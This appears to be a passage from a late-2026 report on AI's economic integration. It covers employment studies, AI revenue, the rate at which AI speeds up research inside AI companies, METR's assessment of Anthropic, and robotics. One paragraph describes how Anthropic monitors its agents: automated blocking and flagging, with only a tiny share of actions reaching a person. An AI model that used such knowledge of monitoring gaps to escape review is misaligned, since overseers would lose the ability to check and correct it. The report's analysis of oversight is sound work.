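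Profits also show little effect from AI. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Peck cites the economist Torsten Slok, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins were flat among large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

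Weak results are as consistent with the early part of the productivity J-curve as with the view that AI is of little use. Profit is a poor sign of integration in any case. If every insurer used AI to do most of the work of handling claims and halved the cost, competition would push premiums down and profits might not change.

### Jobs

Studies of employment measure different people at different times, so their results can seem to conflict. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect on pay or hours by the end of 2024 and ruled out average changes of more than about 2%. Workers who used chatbots saved around 3% of their time.

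Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They too found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no similar gap. The gap among young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

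The two studies are compatible, because an average over all workers could easily hide a change confined to new recruits, and the Danish data end before AI agents were much use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result is more relevant for late 2026, but it does not prove that AI is the cause. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. But the gap widened steadily through 2026, which makes this explanation less convincing than it was a year earlier.

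Few firms report that AI has led them to cut jobs. In the Census Bureau's latest survey round, 2.0% said AI had reduced their employment over six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change, according to Tabarrok. Two years earlier, 2.6% reported a decrease and 2.8% an increase. These are probably shares of AI-using firms only, because the earlier figures add up to 5.4% at a time when only about 5% of all firms used AI. TechInformed describes the 2% as a share of all firms, which would mean that roughly one in nine AI-using firms had cut jobs, rather than one in 50.

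A small average can hide differences between firms. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in reorganising around it, were more likely to have cut jobs. After accounting for those two factors, they found no such link for use by individual workers. This fits the idea that delegating work to AI replaces people and occasional use does not, though the data show only a correlation.

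Announced layoffs are weaker evidence. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Lichtenberg reports. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and posts that companies never refill, and it depends on the reasons companies choose to give for layoffs. A separate count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, although AI became more capable over those months.

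Gradual hiring cuts seem more common than layoffs. Among service firms in the New York region that use AI, 4% had laid people off because of it and about 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Another 13% had hired more, and just over a third had retrained staff.

### What AI companies' revenue adds

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to its securities filing of 2 November. Over almost the same period, the share of American employees using AI daily grew more slowly, from 10% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) to 16%.

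Competition explains part of the difference. In Ramp's data, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026 as the provider with the most paying businesses. But OpenAI's share had only levelled off, so customers switching providers probably explain only a small part of the twelvefold rise. Most of it must come from customers each spending much more.

Surveys that ask whether or how often people use AI miss growth in how much work they delegate to it. An engineer who asked AI one question each morning in 2025 and had ten agents working all day in 2026 counts as a daily user in both years. A company that moves from a few chat subscriptions to automatic processing of all its paperwork answers "yes" to the Census Bureau in both years. AI companies' revenue reflects both changes, so it is better than surveys at detecting growth in delegation, especially when a few firms account for most of that growth.

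Revenue is also a seriously flawed measure of reliance on AI. Customers can pay for AI without getting much from it. Peck describes an executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had achieved. Start-ups may be spending investors' money that will run out, and a good deal of the spending is on programming, so total revenue is a poor guide to how far hospitals or law firms rely on AI. Revenue can also understate reliance when prices fall, because customers can hand over more work without spending more.

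The price of AI work also determines how much human work a given revenue represents. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue equals $68 billion a year. Suppose that the world's knowledge workers earn a round $30 trillion a year, and that all of Anthropic's revenue pays for work people would otherwise have done. If AI costs a tenth as much as the people it replaces, that revenue represents $680 billion of human work, or about 2% of the total. If AI costs a hundredth as much, it represents 23%. The 23% figure cannot be right, because productivity and employment statistics would look very different if one company's AI had taken over nearly a quarter of all knowledge work. The 2% figure would be higher if it included other companies' sales, and lower if it excluded spending that replaces nobody.

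### How far and how fast

The evidence on delegation, time saved and revenue all suggests that AI does at most a few percent of cognitive work, far below the 80% share used earlier to define deep integration. Estimates of how long it would take to reach that share depend on which measure of growth is used. The table converts each measure into k, the speed of the adoption curves used earlier, where 0.5 was slow and 1.5 was fast.

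| Measure | Change over about a year | Speed k |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | 18% to 25% | 0.4 |
| Employees using AI a few times a week | 23% to 32% | 0.45 |
| Employees using AI daily | 10% to 16% | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's revenue, at its latest quarterly rate | 4.7-fold | 1.5 |

The last row uses the most recent quarter, when revenue grew by 47%. Revenue had grown by about 144% the quarter before, so calculating over the whole year would give an even higher speed.

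The surveys thus match the slow curve, while revenue matches the fast one. If AI does 2% of cognitive work today, it would reach 80% in about ten and a half years at a k of 0.5, and in three and a half years at 1.5. Revenue is probably the better guide to AI's share of work, because the number of users can level off while each user delegates more. But one company's recent growth is a weak basis for forecasting several years ahead, because spending starts from a very low level and the easiest customers usually buy first. In its filing, Anthropic lists organisations' "natural resistance to change" as an obstacle to growth.

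Surveys do not yet show that better agents are speeding up adoption. Daily use was 13% in February 2026, according to Kemp (2026) in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, so it rose by three percentage points in each half of the year to August. Any jump in use caused by AI remote workers, which Leopold Aschenbrenner expected, had not reached most employees by then.

### Why dependence stays out of sight

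None of these records shows how many organisations could go back to working without AI. For example, two accountancy firms could spend the same amount on AI and use it for the same tasks, but one has kept experienced staff who still prepare some accounts by hand, while the other has let them go. The two firms would look the same in every survey, log and sales figure, but only the second would struggle if it lost access to its AI.

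A firm may also depend on AI without knowing it. The St. Louis Fed notes that spending data leave out AI built into other software. A small manufacturer might truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI, while its payroll provider, bank and delivery company rely on it. If those suppliers could not work without AI, the manufacturer could not operate for long without it either.

The fall in hiring of young workers may be the earliest visible sign of dependence on AI. A firm that uses AI for work it once gave to trainees can still go back today, because its senior staff know how to do that work. In fifteen years many of them will have retired, and few people will have been trained to replace them. The firm would then depend on AI even if its AI spending had not changed for a decade.

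Statistical agencies could measure some of this reliance directly by asking businesses how long it would take to restore each function if AI were unavailable for a month, and how many current employees had done the work without it in the past year. When a widely used model goes down for an afternoon, customers' output that day also shows how much they were relying on it, but such a short outage can't show whether they could have managed for a month.

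## Evidence from inside the AI companies

AI companies are the critical case because they can use AI to improve AI. They also rely on it more than almost anyone else. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published figures on AI's role in their research, and METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in a securities filing of October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A few months earlier the company had put the figure at 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Both figures are Anthropic's own and measure only who wrote the code. Engineers still decide what to build, give Claude instructions and review the result.

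Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a more useful figure for delegation. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Here, Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated it on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude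 did none of it fully autonomously.

On the adoption curve used earlier, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months gives a speed k of at least 7 a year, compared with about 0.5 for daily AI use among American employees. At that speed Claude would lead 80% of Anthropic's research by about the end of 2026. But the measure may exaggerate the change. Many tasks could have been just below the line between collaboration and leading, in which case a modest improvement in Claude would have moved them all across it. Claude also rates its own contribution, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the ratings. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

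Anthropic has also given its AI agents more work than its staff could inspect. The agents took more than a billion actions in August, and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for closer review, and around 50 of those reach a person. Checking August's actions at one second each would take one person about 140 working years. Many of Anthropic's engineers could presumably go back to writing code by hand, but they could not do or check this much work.

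OpenAI's figures show that AI's abilities are uneven even within AI research. The company published them in *Research acceleration* (2026) in November, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of them. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents, far more than almost any researcher earns in a day. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

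Choosing what to try next may be the skill that matters most. Anthropic tested this by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and asking Claude for the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. This is some evidence that Claude's research taste is improving, though choosing one step is much easier than choosing a six-month project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that early results from Epoch AI's test of innovation suggest AI cannot yet automate AI research.

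### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report large and growing gains in output from AI. In one early survey, heavy users estimated that AI multiplied their output by a median of two and a mean of more than three, according to figures that the user wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview. By the autumn, staff were informally reporting gains of around twelvefold.

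These numbers are probably too high. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. A survey of heavy users also leaves out colleagues who tried AI and found little use for it. A few very large estimates can also raise the mean, as they seem to have done in the early survey.

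Survey answers can also depend on whether the question is about speed or value, so METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. Suppose a researcher spends an hour using AI to build an interactive data display that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The task went 20 times as fast, but if the display is only as useful as two hours of the researcher's ordinary work, AI has doubled the value of that hour. The researcher would probably never have built the display without AI.

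The rise in the estimates is more informative than their level. If staff always overestimated their gains threefold, a rise in their estimates from two to twelve would still mean a real sixfold improvement. But the surveys asked different people different questions, so even the rise is uncertain.

### Why so much code adds less to progress

In the second quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed about eight times as much code a day as engineers had before AI wrote much of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The October filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level, but Anthropic's research is very unlikely to have sped up that much.

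In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how much an eightfold increase in code would raise research output (METR, 2026). If researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, then in a standard economic model research output rises by the square root of the increase in code, or 2.8-fold. Kwa found that other common models also gave more than a doubling, although some colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

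If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could at most double research, and with it code output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. An eightfold increase in code therefore means people are using code for things they would not have bothered to program before. Some of these are worth little. One commenter on Kwa's note said AI let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but they found good ones about as often as before. The estimate also assumes that AI's code is as good and as concise as people's. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold increase is really fourfold, and research output only doubles.

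Making researchers faster speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because they also need chips for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) assumes that researchers' work and experimental computing are about equally important. Under that assumption, progress in algorithms speeds up by the square root of the increase in researchers' output. Better algorithms are also only part of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, and AI-written code does little to make those runs larger.

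The table applies these steps to the two code figures. The last step uses the growth rates Tadepalli cites, which are 3.6-fold a year from algorithms and 4.5-fold from computing.

| Increase compared with the period before AI helped much | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | 45 times |
| Research output per person | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
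| Speed of progress in algorithms | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| Speed of AI progress overall | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |

In this calculation, a 45-fold increase in code less than doubles AI progress. The figures in the last row are very rough because the calculation leaves out AI's help with work other than coding, which would raise the result, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would lower it.

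### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about actual progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing used for training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR depends on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude for the work.

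METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

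When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, so that combining them with Anthropic's gives a misleading trend. The difference between the estimates matters a great deal, since 1.4 could be a fairly ordinary fluctuation while 1.9 would be a major change.

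METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and estimates that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Earlier in the year, the speed-up of AI research was one of the scenario's predictions that reality lagged furthest behind.

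Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated that doubling overall progress would require researchers to become four to nine times faster at first, and perhaps ten times faster by the autumn. AI has to help more over time just to keep progress at twice the old pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and Anthropic cannot hire people much faster than before. The tenfold gain is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, which makes the staff estimate more believable. The agreement is weak evidence, however, because Cotra's assumptions are simple and the result could easily be half or double.

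Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the assessment, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers can therefore examine some of the evidence for the doubling but cannot check the 80% figure. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material.

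METR disclosed two other problems. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Neither problem gives much reason to doubt the central estimate.

The restriction to well-specified tasks is more important. These tasks, like much of AI research, have clear instructions and checkable answers. A doubling on them could shorten the capability interval without bringing AI much closer to doing the less well-defined work in the rest of the economy. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". According to Lorica,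 METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports fast improvement in publicly available models, and adds that this improvement is getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Progress meets the threshold if the company observes or expects it to reach twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

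In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

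On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A few days earlier, Cotra had argued from METR's figures that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The disagreement is partly about what the threshold means. METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up meets it if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling, but not if AI alone has to double the pace. The starting rate also matters, because METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects a large acceleration soon, but it adds little to METR's evidence that one has already happened.

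### Google DeepMind's different result

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above this trend, but Google credited this to more computing and organisational investment.

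Yet Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November that AI that helps build its successors is a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was explaining both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the release of four versions in five weeks. AI agents already control part of the computing that Google uses to develop the next Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

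Both statements could be true. The October report came out with the first of the four models, so AI may have helped more with the later ones. AI could also be a major factor without making progress faster than before, if its help only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Google's data would then show steady progress.

The two statements also had different purposes. The October report was a formal safety assessment, in which a finding of strong acceleration could have led to demands for stricter precautions. In the interview, Kavukcuoglu was explaining the company's success. The report is better evidence because it includes a measurement, which the interview apparently did not. If the steady index is accurate, Anthropic's doubling may not have been typical of the leading companies in autumn 2026, even though all of them used AI to write most of their code.

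Heavy use of AI in research therefore does not guarantee a short capability interval. But if Anthropic's pace continued and spread to its rivals, it could change whether deep integration or strongly superhuman AI comes first. At double speed, progress that would have taken three years would take 18 months. Deep integration takes 2.4 years in the earlier example, so strongly superhuman AI would come first. This adjustment does not apply to the forecasts that already allow for AI speeding up research.

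### Models that most customers cannot use

AI companies can use a model before they sell it, and they can keep their strongest models from most customers. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to selected users and offers other models to the general public. Its chart of engineers' output shows that staff got Mythos Preview before the model's release. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in the autumn also came from internal models. A research version of Claude that was not on general sale found Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP.

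Anthropic's capability index gives a rough idea of how far a restricted model can be ahead of general-release models. Before Mythos Preview, the company's best models gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, a restricted model released in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-release model that followed it, scored 1.0 point above. That 4.8-point difference is about four months of progress at the earlier pace. AInauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests* describes a later case from Anthropic's 2026 risk report, in which a model called only "Model 2" did better than Mythos 5 at research tasks. The company does not regularly publish such comparisons, so the gap may have been longer or shorter at other times.

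Customers cannot start adopting a model until they can buy it, so this gap adds to the adoption lag. If deep integration takes 2.4 years from the public release of roughly human-level AI, a four-month gap brings the total to about 2.7 years from when the company first had it internally. Integration would still come first if strongly superhuman AI took three years to follow. If the company held the model back for a year, the total would be 3.4 years and strongly superhuman AI would come first.

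AI companies have reasons both to release new models quickly and to hold them back. They need revenue, and a company that waits too long may lose customers to a rival with a similar model. But they may also fear that criminals will misuse a strong model, or prefer to use scarce chips for research. The case for holding back grows stronger as models become more useful for research, because competitors could buy access to a released model and use it to speed up their own work.

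How much progress those four months can hide also depends on the pace of research. At Anthropic's historical pace, a model four months ahead would be only about 4.5 points better on the company's index. If AI made research ten times as fast, the company could make as much progress in four months as it previously would have in more than three years, before the public saw any of it.

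## Robots and the automation of physical work

An AI company can offer a new model to every customer within a day, but a robot has to be built, delivered and repaired. AI will therefore probably take over most office work before most physical work. The Industrial Revolution instead automated muscle first and made mental work more valuable, as the economist Anton Korinek explained in an interview published by the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. Much of the work people still do with their hands, such as wiring a house or turning a patient in bed, needs sight, touch and judgement as well as strength.

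### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He argued that this was because evolution had refined animals' senses and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Walking feels easy only because our brains handle the complex control it requires unconsciously.

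Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, and the results of 2026 fit it well. By the start of December 2026, a mathematician working with AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the best robot model on RoboDojo, a simulated test, had an average success rate of 36%. It ranked ahead of entries from Nvidia and OpenAI, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

We can't infer from the paradox how long the gap will last. Recognising objects in photographs was also very hard for computers in 1988, and they now do it well. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that the gap will close once AI can do every job that people can do remotely. Those jobs include animation and mechanical engineering, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so Binder thinks an AI that had mastered them all could also operate a robot. He doesn't think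 hardware is the obstacle, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots.

The argument is persuasive for AI that can do all remote work, but roughly human-level AI, as defined here, does only most cognitive work, and does it unevenly. It could run an accounts department and still be very bad at folding shirts, so AI could be deeply integrated into the economy well before there are capable robots.

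### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there was no comparable record of how people use their hands. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this shortage a "100,000-year data gap" in *Science Robotics* in 2025, because a person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model.

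Companies often collect robot data by having a person steer the robot through a task, which yields one hour of data per hour of work. If 10,000 people did this full time, they would need about 44 years to record 100,000 years of movement.

Simulation is much faster. Figure, an American robot maker, reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained its robot's whole-body control system in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Even if each ran no faster than real life, together they would produce 100,000 years of experience in six months. Realism is the harder problem. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for walking and acrobatics, but finds it much less useful for handling objects, where a small error in the simulated friction can make a grip fail.

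Robots can also learn from recordings of people. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a robot that learned from human video to navigate cluttered homes, without any robot demonstrations. In September 2026 the company tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, in 30 unfamiliar homes. It completed 56% of its attempts at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). This is good evidence that human data can fill part of the gap in training data, although Figure ran the test itself, and few households would accept a 44% failure rate.

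Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data as they work. A fleet of 100,000 robots running day and night would record 100,000 years of activity in one year. But the data would have to be varied, and a robot that moves the same car part all day soon adds nothing new.

Variety matters because robots struggle most with unfamiliar situations. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task in a new place or with new objects, the biggest challenge in robotics. The company builds models that can control many kinds of robot, and in October 2026 it began offering them to developers online. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers still upload their own data to adapt a model to each application. Two weeks after the launch, the company had no revenue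 but was in talks with investors that would value it at about $20 billion, according to Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026).

### Touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots cannot learn skilled handwork from video alone, because video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, and engineers have no established way to record what these receptors detect. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to take a match from a box and light it when their fingertips were numbed.

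Robot makers have started to give their robots a sense of touch. Figure's robot has sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms. It has unscrewed bottle caps, picked single pills out of an organiser and pushed exact volumes from a syringe, according to VnExpress's *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes separating two pieces of fabric as a harder test, since too much force distorts the cloth and too little fails to grip it.

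The person with numb fingers in the match experiment did light the match, so poor touch may make a robot slow rather than useless. Slow robots can still be profitable. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. At a quarter of the speed it would take 24 weeks, which many factories would accept. Frequent failures would be a bigger problem than slowness, because the factory would have to pay somebody to stand by and fix them.

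### Safety certification

An ordinary factory robot's arm stops when someone cuts the power, but a two-legged robot falls over and may hit a person nearby. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting safety rules for industrial robots that have to balance.

Showing that serious accidents are rare takes a lot of testing. To be 95% sure that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a company has to run them for about three million hours without one. If each robot worked 6,000 hours a year, that would take 100 robots five years or 1,000 robots six months. The company might have to start again after a major change to the software.

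Factories can avoid some of this by using robots without legs. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but don't walk, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Homes and hospitals are harder places to use robots because children and patients may not keep their distance.

### What robots do now

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China and about 38,500 in the United States. The federation forecasts that annual installations will grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

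Robots that work outside factories are spreading faster. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to the Federation's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Most do a narrow job, such as carrying goods around a warehouse.

Humanoid robots are the main attempt at a machine that could do many jobs in places built for people. Companies shipped just over 13,000 in 2025, and Figure and Tesla each shipped at most a few hundred of those, according to Fortune (2026). Shipments passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

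Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives estimates for the first half of 2026 ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the Chinese figure at more than 40,000. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the number of ordinary industrial robots.

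Few humanoid robots work in factories or warehouses. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, more than 60% of them for entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19% were for serving or guiding the public, while 13% were for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics, about 4,000 robots between them. An earlier analysis by IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

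A humanoid robot made by Figure has been moving components from containers into trolleys at BMW's plant in South Carolina, but a BMW manager said such robots were still slower than people. Ben Armstrong, who studies industrial performance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the *New York Times* that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines do many repetitive jobs more cheaply.

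### The time needed to build enough robots

Even if an AI model could control robots perfectly, the robots would still have to be built. If 900 million people do cognitive work, as estimated earlier, about 2.7 billion do mainly physical work. Replacing 80% of those physical workers would take about 720 million robots, assuming each robot works at the same speed as a person for three times as many hours a year.

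80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that American car factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War. It suggests that today's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. Building 720 million robots would take about seven years at the lower rate and nine months at the higher one.

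Humanoid production is still far below either figure. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of just over 50,000 in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025, so production would have to grow 2,000-fold to reach 100 million a year. If production kept tripling every year, that would take just under seven years. IDC forecasts slower growth, to about 510,000 shipments in 2030, and at that pace it would take 13 years. These calculations are pessimistic in one respect, because many jobs can be automated without a humanoid, as when a driverless combine harvester replaces its driver.

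Building robots is also only part of the work. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, had made 20,000 by September 2026. It told Global Times that making a prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up supply and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

### Waymo's path from prototype to mass service

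Self-driving cars show how long these steps can take. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. In 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, 17 years after the project began and 11 years after the Austin ride.

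Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. The distance, which Americans drive in about three-quarters of an hour, is still too short to say much about deaths. At the average American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles of human driving would lead to only about three deaths.

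On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways despite their good average record, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time in 2026, but continued to operate on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

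When one human driver ignores a road closure, the police stop that driver. Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake by a few raises doubts about all of them, and a regulator can reasonably restrict the whole fleet. The same would be true of a million robots running one model. A hospital that relied on such robots could lose the use of all its robots in a day because of an accident elsewhere.

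Other robots might not need the 17 years that Waymo did. Waymo spent part of that time developing the technology. Its cars can also kill strangers at full speed, while a warehouse can keep people away from its robots. If a general robot model can learn a second job from a few hours of data, automating each later job should take much less time. Physical Intelligence's customers are testing that idea, but nobody has yet taken such a model from prototype to a service on Waymo's scale.

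### The industrial explosion

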